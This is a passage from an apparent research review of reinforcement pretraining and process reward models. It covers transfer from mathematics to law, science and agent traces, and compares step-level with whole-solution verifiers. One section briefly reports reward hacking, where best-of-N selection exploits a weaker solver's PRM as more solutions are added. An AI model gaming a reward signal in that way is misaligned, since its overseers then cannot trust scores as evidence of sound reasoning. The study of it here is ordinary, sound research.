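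Li and colleagues used a broader mixture of web text, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and mathematics question-and-answer data, and removed text that overlapped with their tests. The accuracy of a four-billion-parameter solver rose from 59.7% to 64.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 50.7% to 56.7% on KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to depend little on prior knowledge. The largest gain, 11.6 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, only brought a smaller solver from 16.7% to 28.3%, slightly above the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options.

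*RLP* tests transfer between subjects most directly. It trains one copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter solver on mathematics alone and another on science alone. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and on three others that the paper groups under science, although one of them, MMLU-Pro, also covers law and history.

| Training text | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.0% | 34.5% |
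| Mathematics only | 48.2% | 41.6% |
| Science only | 49.2% | 39.7% |
| Both | 49.8% | 42.5% |

Each copy improved in the subject it had not trained on about as much as the copy that had trained on it. The paper says science-only training is worse for mathematics than mathematics-only training, but its figures show that science-only training is better. Science-only training did beat mathematics-only training in science, by 1.5 points, when the solver sampled its answers instead of giving its most likely one.

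The solver may have learned general reasoning skills, or it may have learned a habit of thinking at length before answering, which any subject could teach. Learning the habit would still be transfer, but it would be easy to obtain in other ways. The controls give some evidence about which interpretation is closer to the truth.

### Would the same computation have helped anyway?

RLP takes far more computation per document than ordinary pretraining because the solver writes 16 thoughts for each prediction. The thoughts also need to be long. With a limit of 512 tokens per thought, the trained solver scored 24.7% on average, below the original model's 34.0%. It scored 38.9% with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 42.2% with 2,048.

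In the main comparison, the control continued ordinary pretraining on the same text. NVIDIA calls this control compute-matched, but it matches only the number of tokens read. A separate experiment did match the computation, by letting the control read 35 times as much text:

| Training of the 1.7-billion-parameter model | Text read (tokens) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2% |
| Ordinary pretraining, same text | 170 million | 35.0% |
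| Ordinary pretraining, same computation | 6 billion | 38.0% |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.4% |

Extra computation alone accounts for 3.9 of the 9.2 points that RLP gained in the average, which counts science twice, once for the most likely answers and once for sampled ones. The other 5.3 points are the best evidence that rewarding thoughts improves a solver more than extra ordinary pretraining does. However, ordinary pretraining doesn't train a model to generate thoughts before answering, so this control can't show whether RLP improved the model's reasoning or only got it to reason before answering.

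The source of the text mattered little, as RLP gave an average of 42.1% with web data and 43.4% with text rich in reasoning. In one place the paper describes the web data as text without reasoning, but elsewhere it describes the data as question-and-answer pairs taken from web pages. Such pairs are closer to the test tasks than most writing, as are the StackExchange posts that supplied most of RATIONALYST's web rationales.

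The other two teams used weaker controls. As a control, Dong and colleagues continued ordinary training on their mathematical text, and the solver's accuracy on 200 questions fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, probably because training on concise human solutions stopped it from writing the long chains of thought it had learned to write. Beating this control proves little, so the fairer comparison is with the untouched model, which their method beat by 5.1 points. Li and colleagues compared their solver with the same model before the new training, and reported no control with equal computation or with further ordinary pretraining.

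### Does the gain survive later training?

Developers now usually train a solver on worked solutions, then with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A gain from earlier training matters less if these later stages would have produced it anyway. Each of the three teams tested this by giving its own solver and a comparison model the same later training. The table shows each solver's lead in points.

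| Method and comparison model | Benchmarks | Lead before later training | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement Pre-Training, against the original model | 200 questions with checkable answers | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| RLP (1.7 billion parameters), against ordinary pretraining on the same text | Five in mathematics | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| The same | Three in science | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| RLP (12 billion parameters), against ordinary pretraining | Overall average | 18.5 | 2.8 |
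| RLPT (4 billion parameters), against the same model without it | Five in mathematics | 5.8 | 1.8 |

(The RLP figures for mathematics are recalculated from the individual scores, because the published averages divide the sum of five benchmarks by six.)

Some of the lead survived in every row, but the leads above two points shrank by more than half, except that of Dong and colleagues, which held up fully. Their later training used only 256 problems and improved the original model by just 1.5 points.

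In the *RLP* paper, scores kept rising with later training, but the comparison models caught up, even though the paper describes its gains as compounding. The small control model also started from a low point in science, because ordinary pretraining had reduced its average there from 34.5% to 32.0%.

The early gain may come from learning to reason before answering, and the 12-billion-parameter model shows this most clearly. After reading 20 trillion tokens, the comparison model scored 24.2% on MMLU-Pro. A slightly earlier version of the same model scored 53.1% after RLP on only 250 million tokens. So little text can hardly have taught it the missing law, history and chemistry, so it more likely learned to use what it already knew. Later training taught the comparison model to do this too, and its score rose to 61.8%, against 67.4% for the RLP model. With sampled answers, the comparison model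 moved ahead on the science benchmarks, by 66.9% to 64.8%.

A lead of two or three points after identical later training is still useful, and it extends beyond mathematics. Extra computation is unlikely to explain the lead for the 12-billion-parameter model, because the comparison model had read about 200 billion more tokens. It might explain the lead for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where RLP used more computation than the control. The paper does not report scores after later training for the small control with equal computation, so it is unclear how much of the 5.3-point lead would last.

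### Adding thoughts on a larger scale

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) combines these rewards with rationales written by a stronger model, in a stage added between pretraining and training on tasks. The solver first learns to imitate thoughts that the teacher model has inserted into pretraining text. It then practises writing its own thoughts before continuing a passage, and a judging model gives a reward of 1 if the continuation is close enough to the real one and 0 if not. The imitation step resembles RATIONALYST's extraction, except that the solver learns from the rationales directly, and the teacher's rationales may contain knowledge the solver lacks.

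*K2-V2* (2025), which presents an open model, generated its training thoughts from scratch. It combined prompt templates for over 100 kinds of reasoning behaviour with real users' questions, then used two 32-billion-parameter models to write the examples. The stated aim was to encourage reasoning in fields where problems with checkable answers are hard to find. Training on a stronger model's thoughts makes it harder to tell why the solver improved, because the solver may pick up the stronger model's knowledge along with its reasoning. RLP avoids this problem because the solver writes its own thoughts.

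### In what sense does this supervise reasoning?

These methods reward a thought for predicting text, and no person or program checks whether the thought is valid. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) makes a similar point about the whole family of methods, which use prediction as a "pseudo-reward" because raw text contains no objective test of correctness.

RLP's feedback is also coarse, because each reward applies to a whole thought, which may run to 2,000 tokens and contain dozens of steps. If one step is wrong but the thought still predicts the next word, every step gets the same credit. Within a thought, this is outcome supervision, with the next word of the text as the outcome. RLP can in principle give a reward at every token of a document, but the experiments used one randomly chosen token per document.

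That author may be wrong, and if a web page claims that there are two days in a day, a thought that leads to this claim earns a higher reward than one that points out the mistake. Much of any text also depends on style rather than logic. *Quiet-STaR* presents as useful a thought that came just before the words "trickiest for students" and read "in some sense - to be the more difficult", which is a rough draft of the next words and contains no reasoning. A published thought from Dong and colleagues' solver is about whether the page uses headings and whether the next token might begin with a space.

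In reliable text, valid reasoning is often the best way to predict what follows. A thought that subtracts 23 from 58 makes "35" more likely only if the subtraction is correct. *Quiet-STaR* found little benefit for the average token but a larger one for difficult tokens, including the names of applicable theorems and the first words of the next step in a proof. The reward for better prediction is therefore closest to real supervision of reasoning in textbooks and proofs, where step labels are already easiest to obtain. It is furthest from such supervision in text whose claims are disputed or that could have been worded in many ways, as in much of law and everyday argument.

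Accuracy scores don't measure how often the thoughts are sound, so Uesato and colleagues had people read their solvers' solutions. Dong and colleagues instead counted keywords in their solver's thoughts. Words that suggest a hypothesis, such as "probably", were about 2.6 times as common as when the original model solved problems. This is consistent with the solver having practised guessing what comes next, but keyword counts don't show whether its guesses follow from good reasons.

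## Do process reward models trained on mathematics work in other subjects?

Unlike rewards for predicting text, step labels record whether reasoning is sound, but most existing step labels are for mathematics. The most direct test so far suggests that what process reward models (PRMs) learn from these labels mostly doesn't carry over to distant subjects. PRMs trained on mathematics helped select better answers in mathematics, physics and chemistry, but made almost no difference in law, history or philosophy.

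Zeng and colleagues tested this in early 2025. They sampled 150 questions from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, discarded 41 duplicates and generated solutions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the main comparison, they chose among 16 solutions to each question by majority voting, weighting each solution by its lowest step score. The table gives the accuracy of plain majority voting and the points that each PRM added to it. The first three PRMs were trained only on mathematics. VersaPRM, in the last column, is the PRM that the team developed to improve on them.

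| Subject | Majority voting | Math-Shepherd | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +1.73 | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +3.34 | +2.94 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +1.46 | +2.00 | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Engineering | 51.67% | −0.60 | +1.46 | +0.60 | +3.60 |
| Computer science | 55.80% | +0.27 | +0.33 | +0.60 | +2.80 |
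| Business | 61.34% | +0.87 | +1.68 | +1.28 | +3.16 |
| Biology | 75.38% | +0.00 | +0.31 | +1.00 | +4.62 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | −0.13 | +0.34 | +0.47 | +4.30 |
| Law | 35.93% | +1.31 | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.67 | +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.47 |

Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM and LlamaPRM800K were both trained on the human labels in PRM800K, but they started from different base models. Despite its name, the Qwen model in this test is not the PRM that Alibaba's team trained on filtered labels. The Qwen model's gain of 4.80 points in mathematics amounts to about seven questions, compared with half a question in law and a third of a question in history. The fractions probably arise because each score is an average over several draws of 16 solutions.

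The gains in physics and chemistry agree with Lightman and colleagues' examination results, in which a mathematics PRM slightly outperformed voting in both sciences. The gains seem to depend on how much calculation a subject involves. Business gained more than biology, perhaps because business questions often involve sums of money. Computer science gained almost nothing, even though Zeng and colleagues class it as close to mathematics.

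The single-subject figures are imprecise. Voting scores 56.75% in the paper's combined row for physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science, but its four separate scores average 56.17%. The two figures should match because the four subjects have equal numbers of questions. They most likely differ because they come from different samples of solutions. The 0.58-point difference is larger than a gain of a third of a point in one subject. The overall pattern is more reliable because it holds across the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, which have about 1,300 questions in total. The three mathematics PRMs added 0.40 to 0.86 points in those subjects.

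Weighted voting is also a lenient test of a PRM. A PRM that understood nothing about law and gave every solution to a law question the same score would do no harm, because weighted voting would return the same answer as majority voting. Best-of-N is a stricter test because it returns the single solution with the highest score. Under best-of-N, the public mathematics PRMs did no better than majority voting in any group of subjects outside mathematics.

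### Step labels for fourteen subjects

VersaPRM is LlamaPRM800K with further training on step labels from all 14 subjects. To make the labels, Zeng and colleagues took 5,750 other questions from MMLU-Pro, at most 500 per subject, and had the same eight-billion-parameter solver write 16 solutions to each. They removed solutions that were too long or had no readable answer, which left 84,098.

The team then used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to find the first bad step in each solution. The prompt included the correct answer and defined a bad step as one that is incorrect, hard to verify, off-topic or a dead end. The model found no bad step in 36,935 solutions and at least one in the other 47,163. The team counted steps before the first bad one as correct and discarded everything after it.

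The VersaPRM team checked 90 of these judgements by hand. They agreed with 83% of the judgements that a solution was sound (25 of 30) and 70% of those that located a bad step (42 of 60). From this they estimate that about three-quarters of the solutions have correct labels, compared with their figure of around 80% for PRM800K. With samples this small, either agreement rate could be off by more than ten points.

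The labels depend heavily on the labelling model's instructions. When the team removed both the definitions and the right answer from them, agreement fell from 83% to 7% on the solutions the model had originally accepted, but only from 70% to 62% on the faulty ones. The model had apparently begun to label almost everything as faulty. Because the team removed both at once, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. If it was the answer, this method needs an answer key almost as much as completion labels do.

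The new labels helped in every subject. In law, LlamaPRM800K gave about one more correct answer than voting, and VersaPRM gave between 11 and 12 more. In their abstract, Zeng and colleagues compare this gain of 7.9 points with 1.3 for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM. Their tables show that the 1.31-point gain was Math-Shepherd's and that Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM gained only 0.35, so the gap between VersaPRM and Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM is wider than the abstract states.

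VersaPRM also helped when other models wrote the solutions, with a similar pattern of results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On the law questions, it improved slightly on voting even with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, and did better than the Qwen PRM. Zeng and colleagues call that result preliminary, since it rests on one subject and 16 solutions per question.

### Did VersaPRM learn to check reasoning or to recognise the benchmark?

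VersaPRM's training and test data come from the same benchmark and the same solver, Llama, so it could have improved by adapting to the format and Llama's writing style without getting better at judging reasoning in law or biology.

Zeng and colleagues tested this by training two more PRMs, both starting from LlamaPRM800K. One learned only from the mathematics part of the new data, and the other from an equally large random sample of all 14 subjects. Each set can have held at most 8,000 solutions, because there were no more than 500 mathematics questions with 16 solutions each. Both PRMs saw solutions in the same format from the same solver. If familiarity with the format and solver were the whole explanation, they should have done equally well, but the PRM with mixed training did better outside mathematics and slightly better in mathematics.

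This is good evidence that the variety of subjects mattered, but weaker evidence that training on one subject improves performance in another. LlamaPRM800K had already trained on a large set of mathematics labels, so a few thousand more may have improved it little, while its first labels in biology or law could have improved it a lot. The small advantage in mathematics might be due to insights from other subjects, as the team suggests, or to diminishing returns from additional mathematics labels.

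The mixed sample also included law, so the gain in law doesn't show transfer to a new subject. The paper doesn't report training on 13 subjects and testing on the one left out, although its data would allow this for each of the 14 subjects. If VersaPRM still added four or five points in law without law labels, a developer might be able to cover unlabelled subjects by labelling a varied selection of others. If the gain fell back to one point, every subject would need its own labels.

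Zeng and colleagues also trained a version of VersaPRM from plain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without the PRM800K training. This version did worse than the original in mathematics but about as well in the other subjects. So once a PRM had labels from those subjects, PRM800K's hundreds of thousands of human labels on mathematics made no noticeable difference to its performance in them.

### Harder problems

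Transfer within mathematics has gone better. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained reward models on easier problems and applied them to harder ones, based on the idea that judging a solution can be easier than producing it. But earlier PRMs' F1 scores on ProcessBench fell sharply as the problems got harder, and two later designs are meant to prevent this.

Zhu and colleagues add solved examples to the PRM's prompt. For each new problem, a program uses embeddings to find the most similar questions in a collection of solved problems, and adds them with their labelled solutions. It then searches the solutions of similar questions for steps resembling the one under review, and adds these too. The search is limited to similar questions because the same term can mean different things in different problems, as when p stands for a prime number in one and a probability in another.

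*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a generative verifier. Its PRM takes as input the problem, the earlier steps and its verdicts on them, the current step and the rest of the solution. Before giving a verdict, it generates an analysis of whether the current step is consistent with the earlier steps, is supported by later ones, is valid in itself and still helps answer the original question.

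| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues, without retrieved examples | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues, with retrieved examples | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| GPRM, four billion parameters | 73.1 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 75.1 |

Retrieval raised the average F1 from 59.9 to 65.8. It helped most on the easiest problems, with a gain of nine points, and narrowed the gap between MATH and Omni-MATH only from 16.6 points to 13.8. Retrieving questions alone gave a higher average (65.0) than retrieving steps alone (63.0). Unfamiliar problems may therefore reduce a PRM's performance more than unfamiliar solution methods do, but the retrieved questions come with their solutions, so they also give the PRM more examples of solution methods. The comparison without retrieval included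 no examples at all, so it is unclear whether similar examples work better than random ones.

GPRM's accuracy barely depends on problem difficulty, and it is higher on Omni-MATH than on grade-school problems. Its labels come from PRM800K and from errors that a much larger model inserted into solutions from OpenMathInstruct-2, a collection of synthetic problems. If those problems are no harder than the ones in MATH, this is the strongest of the three results on generalising from easy to hard problems.

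However, the training may not explain all of GPRM's advantage. GPRM starts from Qwen3, a more recent and capable family of models than the one used for the older Qwen PRM. Its input also includes the steps that come after the one it is judging. When Zhang, Jiao and colleagues hid these later steps from a version of GPRM that had completed only the first stage of training, its average fell from 72.3 to 56.3, almost exactly the score of the older Qwen PRM. Using later steps is legitimate when the solution is already complete, but it is less useful for guiding a solver, because the solver must first finish every candidate. This increased the number of tokens per problem by 72% in the team's test of guided search.

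### Solutions by a stronger solver

A developer who labels solutions by one solver will usually want to apply the PRM to the next, better one. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* tests this with completion labels, using a new formula for the step score. The formula replaces the plain share of successful completions with

step score = (1 ÷ η) × ln(average of e^(η × r) over the completions)

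Here r is 1 for a completion that reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the experimenter chooses η. The score is close to the soft label when η is near zero and close to the hard label when η is very large. If 4 of 16 completions succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. The main experiments use η = 2, which gives a score of 0.48 in this example, and η = 10, which gives 0.86.

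The formula comes from a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards a solver for right answers but penalises it for moving far from its original behaviour. A middling η is useful for transfer because it gives lenient scores to steps from which the labelling solver only sometimes recovers. A stronger solver might finish from such a step nearly every time. But if none of the 16 completions succeeds, the score is 0 for any η, so the formula can't help with steps that are completely beyond the weaker solver.

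The main test of a stronger solver used labels from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct and solutions from OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, which solves 66.2% of Lightman's 500 test problems in a single attempt. The table gives best-of-N accuracy for each kind of label.

| Solutions per problem | New formula | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.1% | 67.5% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 70.4% | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| 16 | 70.5% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
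| 32 | 70.3% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| 64 | 70.4% | 68.3% | 68.8% |

A PRM trained on a weaker solver's work still helped, by about 21 problems in 500. Its results stopped improving after the first eight solutions, and those of the other two PRMs eventually worsened, which the team attributes to reward hacking. They suspect a PRM trained this way has learned only the weaker solver's behaviour and gives low scores to steps that solver couldn't finish.

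Their own results weaken this explanation. When the same PRM chose among solutions by DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, the solver that had produced its labels, accuracy rose only from 50.8% with four solutions to 53.1% with 32, a gain of 2.3 points compared with 1.2 for the stronger solver. Accuracy was nearly flat with both solvers, so the unfamiliar solver can be at most part of the cause. Soft labels also did worse than the new formula by a similar margin with either solver, so the formula's advantage isn't specific to transfer. The test did not include majority voting, which might have gained as much from 64 solutions.

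### Training on invented logic problems

A PRM for mathematics needs some mathematical knowledge, so it is hard to tell whether it has also learned something general about checking an argument. Chi and Wang (2026) avoid this difficulty in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* by training on problems where knowledge of the world cannot help.

Each problem is a chain of deductions from arbitrary rules, told as a story. In one story, the rule is that someone called London either grew up near a coast or learned to navigate by sound, but not both. London grew up far from any coast, so London must have learned to navigate by sound, even though the connection is odd.

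A program makes a faulty version of each chain in four stages:

1. It picks a step in a chain that a symbolic prover has already verified.
2. It inserts a typical mistake, such as treating "exactly one is true" as "both have the same truth value".
3. It works out all the later steps again as though the false conclusion were true, so that the rest of the argument still hangs together.
4. For most kinds of mistake, it checks that the false conclusion really doesn't follow from the earlier steps.

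Both versions then become ordinary prose with the same names and background. The two arguments are identical up to a known point, after which one is wrong, so the step labels are more exact than those from most other sources.

Chi and Wang trained a PRM based on Llama-3.1-8B on these pairs and tested it on the mathematical solutions in ProcessBench. Its average F1 was 4.1 before training, 10.0 after 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000. The Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K scores 56.5 on the same measure. The improvement is transfer because the training contained no mathematics, but the PRM would be of little use for checking mathematics.

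F1 penalises one-sided verdicts so heavily that even the modest improvement may not come from learning to find mistakes. In the results that Zhu and colleagues collected, a small Qwen model for programming gave the right verdict on 47.2% of the OlympiadBench solutions but had an F1 of only 4.1. The untrained Llama model may have been similarly one-sided, in which case any training that made it give both verdicts would have raised its F1. Training a second PRM on the same stories, with the mistakes marked at random places, would show how much of the gain comes from learning where arguments fail.

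Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rewrite 73,829 correct steps from their own data to introduce a plausible error into each, but adding these steps to VersaPRM's training made no significant difference overall. For each error, Llama had to choose between two types picked at random from a list of five, and no prover checked that the rewritten step was wrong.

Chi and Wang's other experiment tests transfer in the opposite direction, from mathematics to logic. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven problem sets. These cover formal deduction, inference between sentences, the order of events and object tracking, and include a version of MMLU-Pro without the mathematical questions.

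| Method of choosing among eight solutions | Average of seven sets | MMLU-Pro without mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| Qwen model without further training | 56.7% | 40.9% |
| Public Qwen model adapted to mathematics | 61.0% | 44.5% |
| The same, "800K" version | 60.1% | 44.2% |
| PRM trained on the invented logic problems | 61.5% | 45.8% |

The models adapted to mathematics did nearly as well as the PRM trained on logic. This makes sense for formal deduction, which resembles a proof. The result in the last column is more surprising. Mathematics training improved results there by more than three points, while Zeng and colleagues found almost no benefit on much the same kind of question.

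The two results may differ because Qwen models scored a Qwen solver's work here, whereas a Qwen PRM scored a Llama solver's work in the earlier test. The voting baselines here are also questionable. On the object-tracking problems, voting scored 31.3%, while every other method reached at least 54%. In the parallel experiment with a Llama solver, voting scored 72.0% on one set, which is higher than the 60.4% the paper reports for the best possible choice among the same solutions. Until someone repeats the experiment, the comparison by Zeng and colleagues is the safer guide to ordinary subjects, because its voting baselines have no such anomalies and it gives results for every subject.

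### A mathematics PRM on science, code and agents

GPRM is a cleaner test of transfer than many "general" PRMs because all of its step labels come from mathematics. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues tested it on a mixed benchmark in which a reward model must score correct responses higher than incorrect ones. GPRM scored each response by the share of steps it classified as correct. The table compares it with three other reward models from the paper.

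| Reward model | MATH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA (science) | MBPP-Plus (code) | IFEval (following instructions) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPRM, four billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

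This is a respectable result for a small model, and the team concludes that its skills "transfer effectively beyond mathematical domains". The comparison doesn't establish that, because it has no row for Qwen3 before the mathematics training. Qwen3 is a general model that can already answer many science questions and interpret code, so it might have scored 0.60, or even 0.64, without any step labels. If the mathematics training were behind GPRM's scores, GPRM should also stand out most on MATH, but several of the general reward models beat it there, and it compares best on code.

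The same gap affects the team's other test, which uses records of AI agents doing household tasks in a text-based world, shopping online and answering research questions. The task is to find the earliest step that led to failure. GPT-4.1 found it in 28.0% of cases when asked directly and in 45.0% with AgentDebug, a method designed for this purpose. GPRM found it in 47.0% of cases with four billion parameters and in 54.0% with 14 billion. These scores are impressive for a verifier with no training on agents, and they contrast with the finding in *ToolPRMBench* that mathematics training doesn't carry over directly to tool use. GPRM may have an advantage over most PRMs because it reads the whole record, and the consequences of an agent's mistake often appear several steps later.

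The two sizes of GPRM had similar training, so comparing them hints at where its ability comes from. The larger version was only 1.5 points better on ProcessBench but seven points better on the agents' records. The general ability of the underlying model apparently mattered more in the unfamiliar setting, where the mathematics labels were less useful.

### Missing knowledge or unfamiliar solutions?

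A process reward model trained on mathematics might fail in law because it lacks legal knowledge, which calls for a better base model or access to reference works. Or it might have enough legal knowledge but be unable to tell weak steps from strong ones because it hasn't been trained on legal arguments. In that case, it needs labelled examples.

Two of Zeng and colleagues' comparisons separate these explanations better than any of the later studies. LlamaPRM800K and VersaPRM have the same base model, so they started with the same knowledge of law, yet LlamaPRM800K added about one point and VersaPRM nearly eight. VersaPRM was trained on at most 500 law questions, which is very little material for learning a legal system. Its base model must already have contained much of the knowledge it needed, and the labels trained it to apply that knowledge to individual steps. Some of the gain could still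 come from new legal knowledge, because the labelling model had the right answers, and a training question may have depended on the same rule as a test question.

The other comparison keeps the labels the same and changes the base model. When Zeng and colleagues trained a PRM on the same 14 subjects from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, it did worse than VersaPRM. They attribute this to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge. That explanation also fits the results before the new training, when the Qwen PRM had the larger gain in mathematics and LlamaPRM800K had the larger gain in most other subjects. A three-billion-parameter version of VersaPRM also helped less than the eight-billion-parameter version. However, a Llama model wrote all of these solutions, and a Llama-based PRM may be better at scoring them for that reason.

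Unfamiliarity with the solver or the question format can't be the main problem. The PRM trained only on the mathematics part of the new data had been exposed to both, yet it still did worse in other subjects than the PRM with mixed training. It had not been trained on reasoning in those subjects. A step in a calculation is usually wrong because it breaks a rule that applies everywhere, whereas a step in a legal argument may be wrong because it overlooks an exception or relies on a fact that the question doesn't state. A PRM trained only on calculations has not been trained to detect those kinds of error.

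Lack of knowledge may limit how much a PRM can help in history. Even with labels, VersaPRM added only 1.47 points there, or about two questions. Many history questions depend on whether a claim about the past is true. If the solver gets the claim wrong, a PRM built on the same eight-billion-parameter model will often make the same mistake. Law questions more often state the facts and ask how a rule applies to them, which leaves more for a PRM to check. Differences of a few questions are too small to confirm this explanation, and voting's low score in law also left more room for improvement.

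Retrieval could provide a sharper test. Zhu and colleagues' method adds labelled solutions to similar problems to the prompt, which gives a PRM examples of a type of reasoning without further training. In law, an experiment could compare the effect of supplying labelled solutions to similar cases with that of supplying the text of the relevant rules. If the solutions helped more, a few hundred labelled questions per subject, about what VersaPRM used, might be enough to extend a PRM to most fields that have an answer key. If the rules helped more, PRMs for specialist fields would need access to reference material.

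## Outside mathematics, is feedback on steps better than feedback on whole solutions?

VersaPRM's results show that step labels from law or biology help a process reward model (PRM) in those subjects, but not that the labels are worth the effort of making them. An outcome reward model (ORM) could learn from the same solutions with only an answer key. Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on VersaPRM's dataset in October 2025. Across 14 subjects, a PRM and an ORM chose answers equally well when both gave scores directly, and an ORM that wrote out its check before scoring did better than either. However, a language model produced the step labels, so the comparison is better evidence about these labels than about step feedback in general.

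### Four verifiers for the same solutions

Lee and colleagues varied whether a verifier learns from step labels or from one label per solution, and whether it outputs a score directly (which they call "discriminative") or writes out a check first.

| Verifier | What it learns from | What it produces | Score for the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | One label per solution | One number | That number |
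| Discriminative PRM | Step labels, up to the first bad step | One number per step | The lowest number |
| Generative ORM | Written checks whose verdict matches the solution's label | A written check and a final yes or no | Probability of yes |
| Generative PRM | Written checks whose step verdicts match the step labels | A verdict on each step, up to the first bad one, and a final yes or no | Probability of yes |

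A generative verifier's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. Each verifier writes several checks of every solution (ten in the 14-subject tests), and the solution's final score is the average of the scores from those checks.

QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, generated the written checks for training, four for each solution. For the generative ORM, Lee and colleagues kept the checks whose final verdict agreed with the solution's label. For the generative PRM, a design they took from earlier work on mathematics, they kept the checks that agreed with every step label up to the first bad step.

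All four verifiers started from the same base models, which had 14 billion parameters in the main 14-subject tests. The team trained them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

The generative ORM is also prompted to grade the solution by verifying it step by step. Unlike the generative PRM, it doesn't have to give a verdict on each step, and it can continue after it finds a mistake. So the study doesn't compare checking the steps with ignoring them.

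### What changed outside mathematics

In mathematics, the verifiers were trained on PRM800K and chose among 16 solutions to each problem. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as Lightman and colleagues had found. The smaller of two discriminative ORMs did worse than majority voting. The generative verifiers did better than the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM.

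For the other subjects, Lee and colleagues used the MMLU-Pro questions and the model-written step labels from VersaPRM. They tested each verifier on solutions from five solvers. The table gives best-of-16 accuracy, and its last column gives the share of questions with at least one correct solution among the 16.

| Solver | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | At least one right |
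|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% | 90.2% |

The two discriminative verifiers were within one point of each other for every solver. The generative ORM led the next best verifier by two to five points, which is 42 to 104 of the 2,063 questions. Lee and colleagues report that it was not notably behind the others in any subject.

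They describe the generative PRM as uncompetitive, which is fair relative to the generative ORM. It scored slightly below the discriminative verifiers for three solvers and slightly above them for two. It fell further behind when there were fewer solutions to choose from. With two solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 55.1%, against 57.3% for the discriminative ORM.

Step labels did help here. With Llama-3.1-8B as the solver, the discriminative PRM beat majority voting by more than seven points. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, its lead over voting was only 0.6 points, while the generative ORM still led voting by four.

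The generative ORM needs a lot of computation to gain its advantage, because it writes 160 checks to choose among 16 solutions. Using the same computation to generate more solutions might not help a discriminative ORM much, though. Going from eight solutions to 16 raised its accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B by less than one point, compared with 2.4 points for the generative ORM.

The reversal from mathematics is also smaller than it first appears. In mathematics, the generative ORM was already slightly ahead of the generative PRM, and its lead widened on the olympiad-level problems in ProcessBench, where the larger discriminative PRM also did somewhat worse relative to the discriminative ORM. All of these verifiers had trained on human step labels for mathematics, so something other than the subject or model-written labels must have contributed.

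Lee and colleagues also trained each verifier on one subject at a time. Both discriminative verifiers did much worse than when trained on all 14 subjects, and the ORM's performance fell slightly more. The generative verifiers lost little and sometimes improved. Labels from other subjects might help a discriminative verifier, but the drop could also be due to the single-subject training sets being far smaller. History, for example, had only 81 training questions.

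### Does length work against step scores?

Lee and colleagues attribute much of the PRMs' difficulty to long solutions. The discriminative PRM gives a solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, so each additional step is another chance to reject a sound solution, whereas an ORM judges the whole solution once. If a PRM wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps and its errors are independent, a sound 10-step solution passes 74% of the time and a sound 40-step solution only 30%.

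In practice, a PRM's mistakes are not independent. A PRM that is inaccurate on a topic may wrongly reject five steps in the same solution, which has the same effect as wrongly rejecting one. The pass rate should therefore fall more slowly with length than in this example.

The team also proves a version of the argument. They measure a verifier's error as the difference between the logarithm of its score and the logarithm of the true probability that the solution is right. If a solution's score is the product of its step scores, the logarithms of the step scores add up, and so do their errors. For a discriminative PRM, the theorem is

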